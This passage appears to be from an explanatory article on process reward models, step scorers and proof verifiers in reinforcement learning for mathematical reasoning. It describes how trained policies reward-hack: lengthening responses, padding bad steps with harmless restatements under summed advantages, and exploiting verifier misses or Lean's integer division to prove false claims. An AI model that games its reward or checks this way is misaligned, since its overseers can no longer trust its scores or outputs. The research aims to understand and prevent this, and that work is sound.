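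The method raised average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, law, logic and causal reasoning. Llama-3-8B averaged 49.4% with the method and 43.8% after GRPO with the similarity reward alone. On the mathematics test, it scored 13.6% with the method and 10.9% without it. Neither version used a simple right-or-wrong reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the method compares with ordinary RLVR.

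Wang, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge 1,000 responses by a strict standard. All three link scores were higher on average for the 371 responses it accepted, so the scores carry some information about quality. But an invalid step can still strongly influence the answer or have high causal importance.

The reward was also easy to break. When the researchers removed any one of the three links, average accuracy fell to between 28% and 32%, below the untrained model's 43.6%. The policy had gone back to raising its score by writing longer responses.

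### Step scorers have shortcuts too

A process reward model can learn shortcuts from its own training data. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a solution that includes the step 5 ≤ x ≤ −5. No number satisfies this, but the process reward model gave the step a score of 0.973. They suggest that such models learn to reward features that often accompany good steps, such as a familiar phrase or a certain length.

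Their correction starts by breaking down the scorer's internal activations into a large number of simpler features. They label steps that are wrong but score highly, and look for features that are unusually active or inactive in those steps. They then recalculate each step's score with the suspicious feature set to a range of values, and average the results:

adjusted score = Σ_z E[score | step, feature = z] × P(feature = z)

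Here P(feature = z) is the fraction of all steps where the feature has value z. Suppose a scorer gives a step 0.9 with a stock phrase and 0.3 without it, and half of all steps contain the phrase. The adjusted score is 0.6 either way, so adding the phrase no longer raises it.

Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to select solutions from models they didn't train further. Across six combinations of model and scorer, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The scores of the wrong but highly rated steps fell by only about 0.04 on average. A drop that size would still leave the impossible inequality with a score of about 0.93.

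Some step scorers share the main weakness of answer rewards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had human raters, aided by automatic checks, sort solutions by whether the answer and the reasoning were right. They then scored the solutions with two existing process reward models. Solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning got about as much reward as those with both right, while solutions with sound reasoning but a wrong answer got little more than those with both wrong.

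The way developers label steps could explain this. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models describes some labels that record whether a step is correct and others that estimate how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The second kind would rate cancelling the 6s in 16/64 highly because it gives the right answer, 1/4, even though the method is invalid. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two scorers was trained on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human step labels.

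### Choosing solutions and training on the scores

Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Outcome-based rewards sometimes do better there, and process reward models can suffer from severe reward hacking. DeepSeek also cited reward hacking as a reason for not using trained scorers on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning tasks.

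A flaw in a scorer can do more harm when the scorer is used to train a model than when it is used to pick the best of several responses. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 contains a trick that gets full marks. When a developer picks the best of 16 responses from a fixed model, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one contains the trick, and that chance stays the same each time. During training, each response that contains the trick earns a high reward, which makes the model more likely to use it again. After enough updates, most responses may contain it.

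The way an algorithm adds up step scores can create another opportunity for reward hacking. For example, the version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* calculates the advantage at each step by summing the normalised scores from that step onward. Suppose a solution contains a bad step with a normalised score of −1, followed by four harmless restatements that score +0.5 each. The advantage at the bad step is −1 + 4 × 0.5 = +1, so the update makes that step more likely, and the policy could learn to follow weak reasoning with restatements.

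*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) identifies this kind of addition as a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Its method, PURE, uses the lowest of the later scores instead of their sum, so the bad step in the example keeps its value of −1 however much filler follows. But taking the minimum could also encourage a policy to write very few steps, since each new step can lower the result but never raise it. Checking the final answer helps prevent this, because a nearly empty response will usually get the answer wrong.

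### Rewarding proofs

Another option is to ask for a proof and reward the model only if the derivation passes a check, so that a correct final line isn't enough.

DeepSeekMath-V2 does this with a trained verifier, the model described earlier that grades proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. The grades are used to reward the model that writes the proofs. Because a verifier can report faults that don't exist, the developers also trained it with a second check on whether the reported faults are real. This helps with false alarms, but the second check has nothing to examine if the verifier misses an error and reports no faults.

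Errors that the verifier misses matter most on hard problems, where few proofs are sound. Suppose only 1% of a policy's proofs are sound, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the flawed ones. About 83% of the accepted proofs will then be flawed. Answer rewards have the same problem when sound solutions are rare, because they also reward correct guesses.

A formal proof language avoids this problem. In Lean, a widely used example, the model writes its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. A persuasive style doesn't help, and a lucky guess helps only if the model can also prove it right. If the checking program works properly, every proof that passes is sound.

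However, the checker tests a proof only against the statement it receives, and someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. A bad translation can make a false claim provable. For example, cancelling the 3s in 13/34 gives 1/4, which is wrong. But Lean treats plain numbers as whole numbers by default and rounds down when it divides them. Both 13/34 and 1/4 then equal 0, so Lean will accept a proof that 13/34 = 1/4. If the translation specifies fractions, the false claim can't be proved.

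A formal check also doesn't cover any ordinary-language explanation given with the proof. A model could submit a correct formal proof and still give the reader the digit-cancelling argument for 16/64. If a developer uses another language model to check that the explanation matches the proof, or that the translation matches the problem, that part of the reward again depends on a trained judge.
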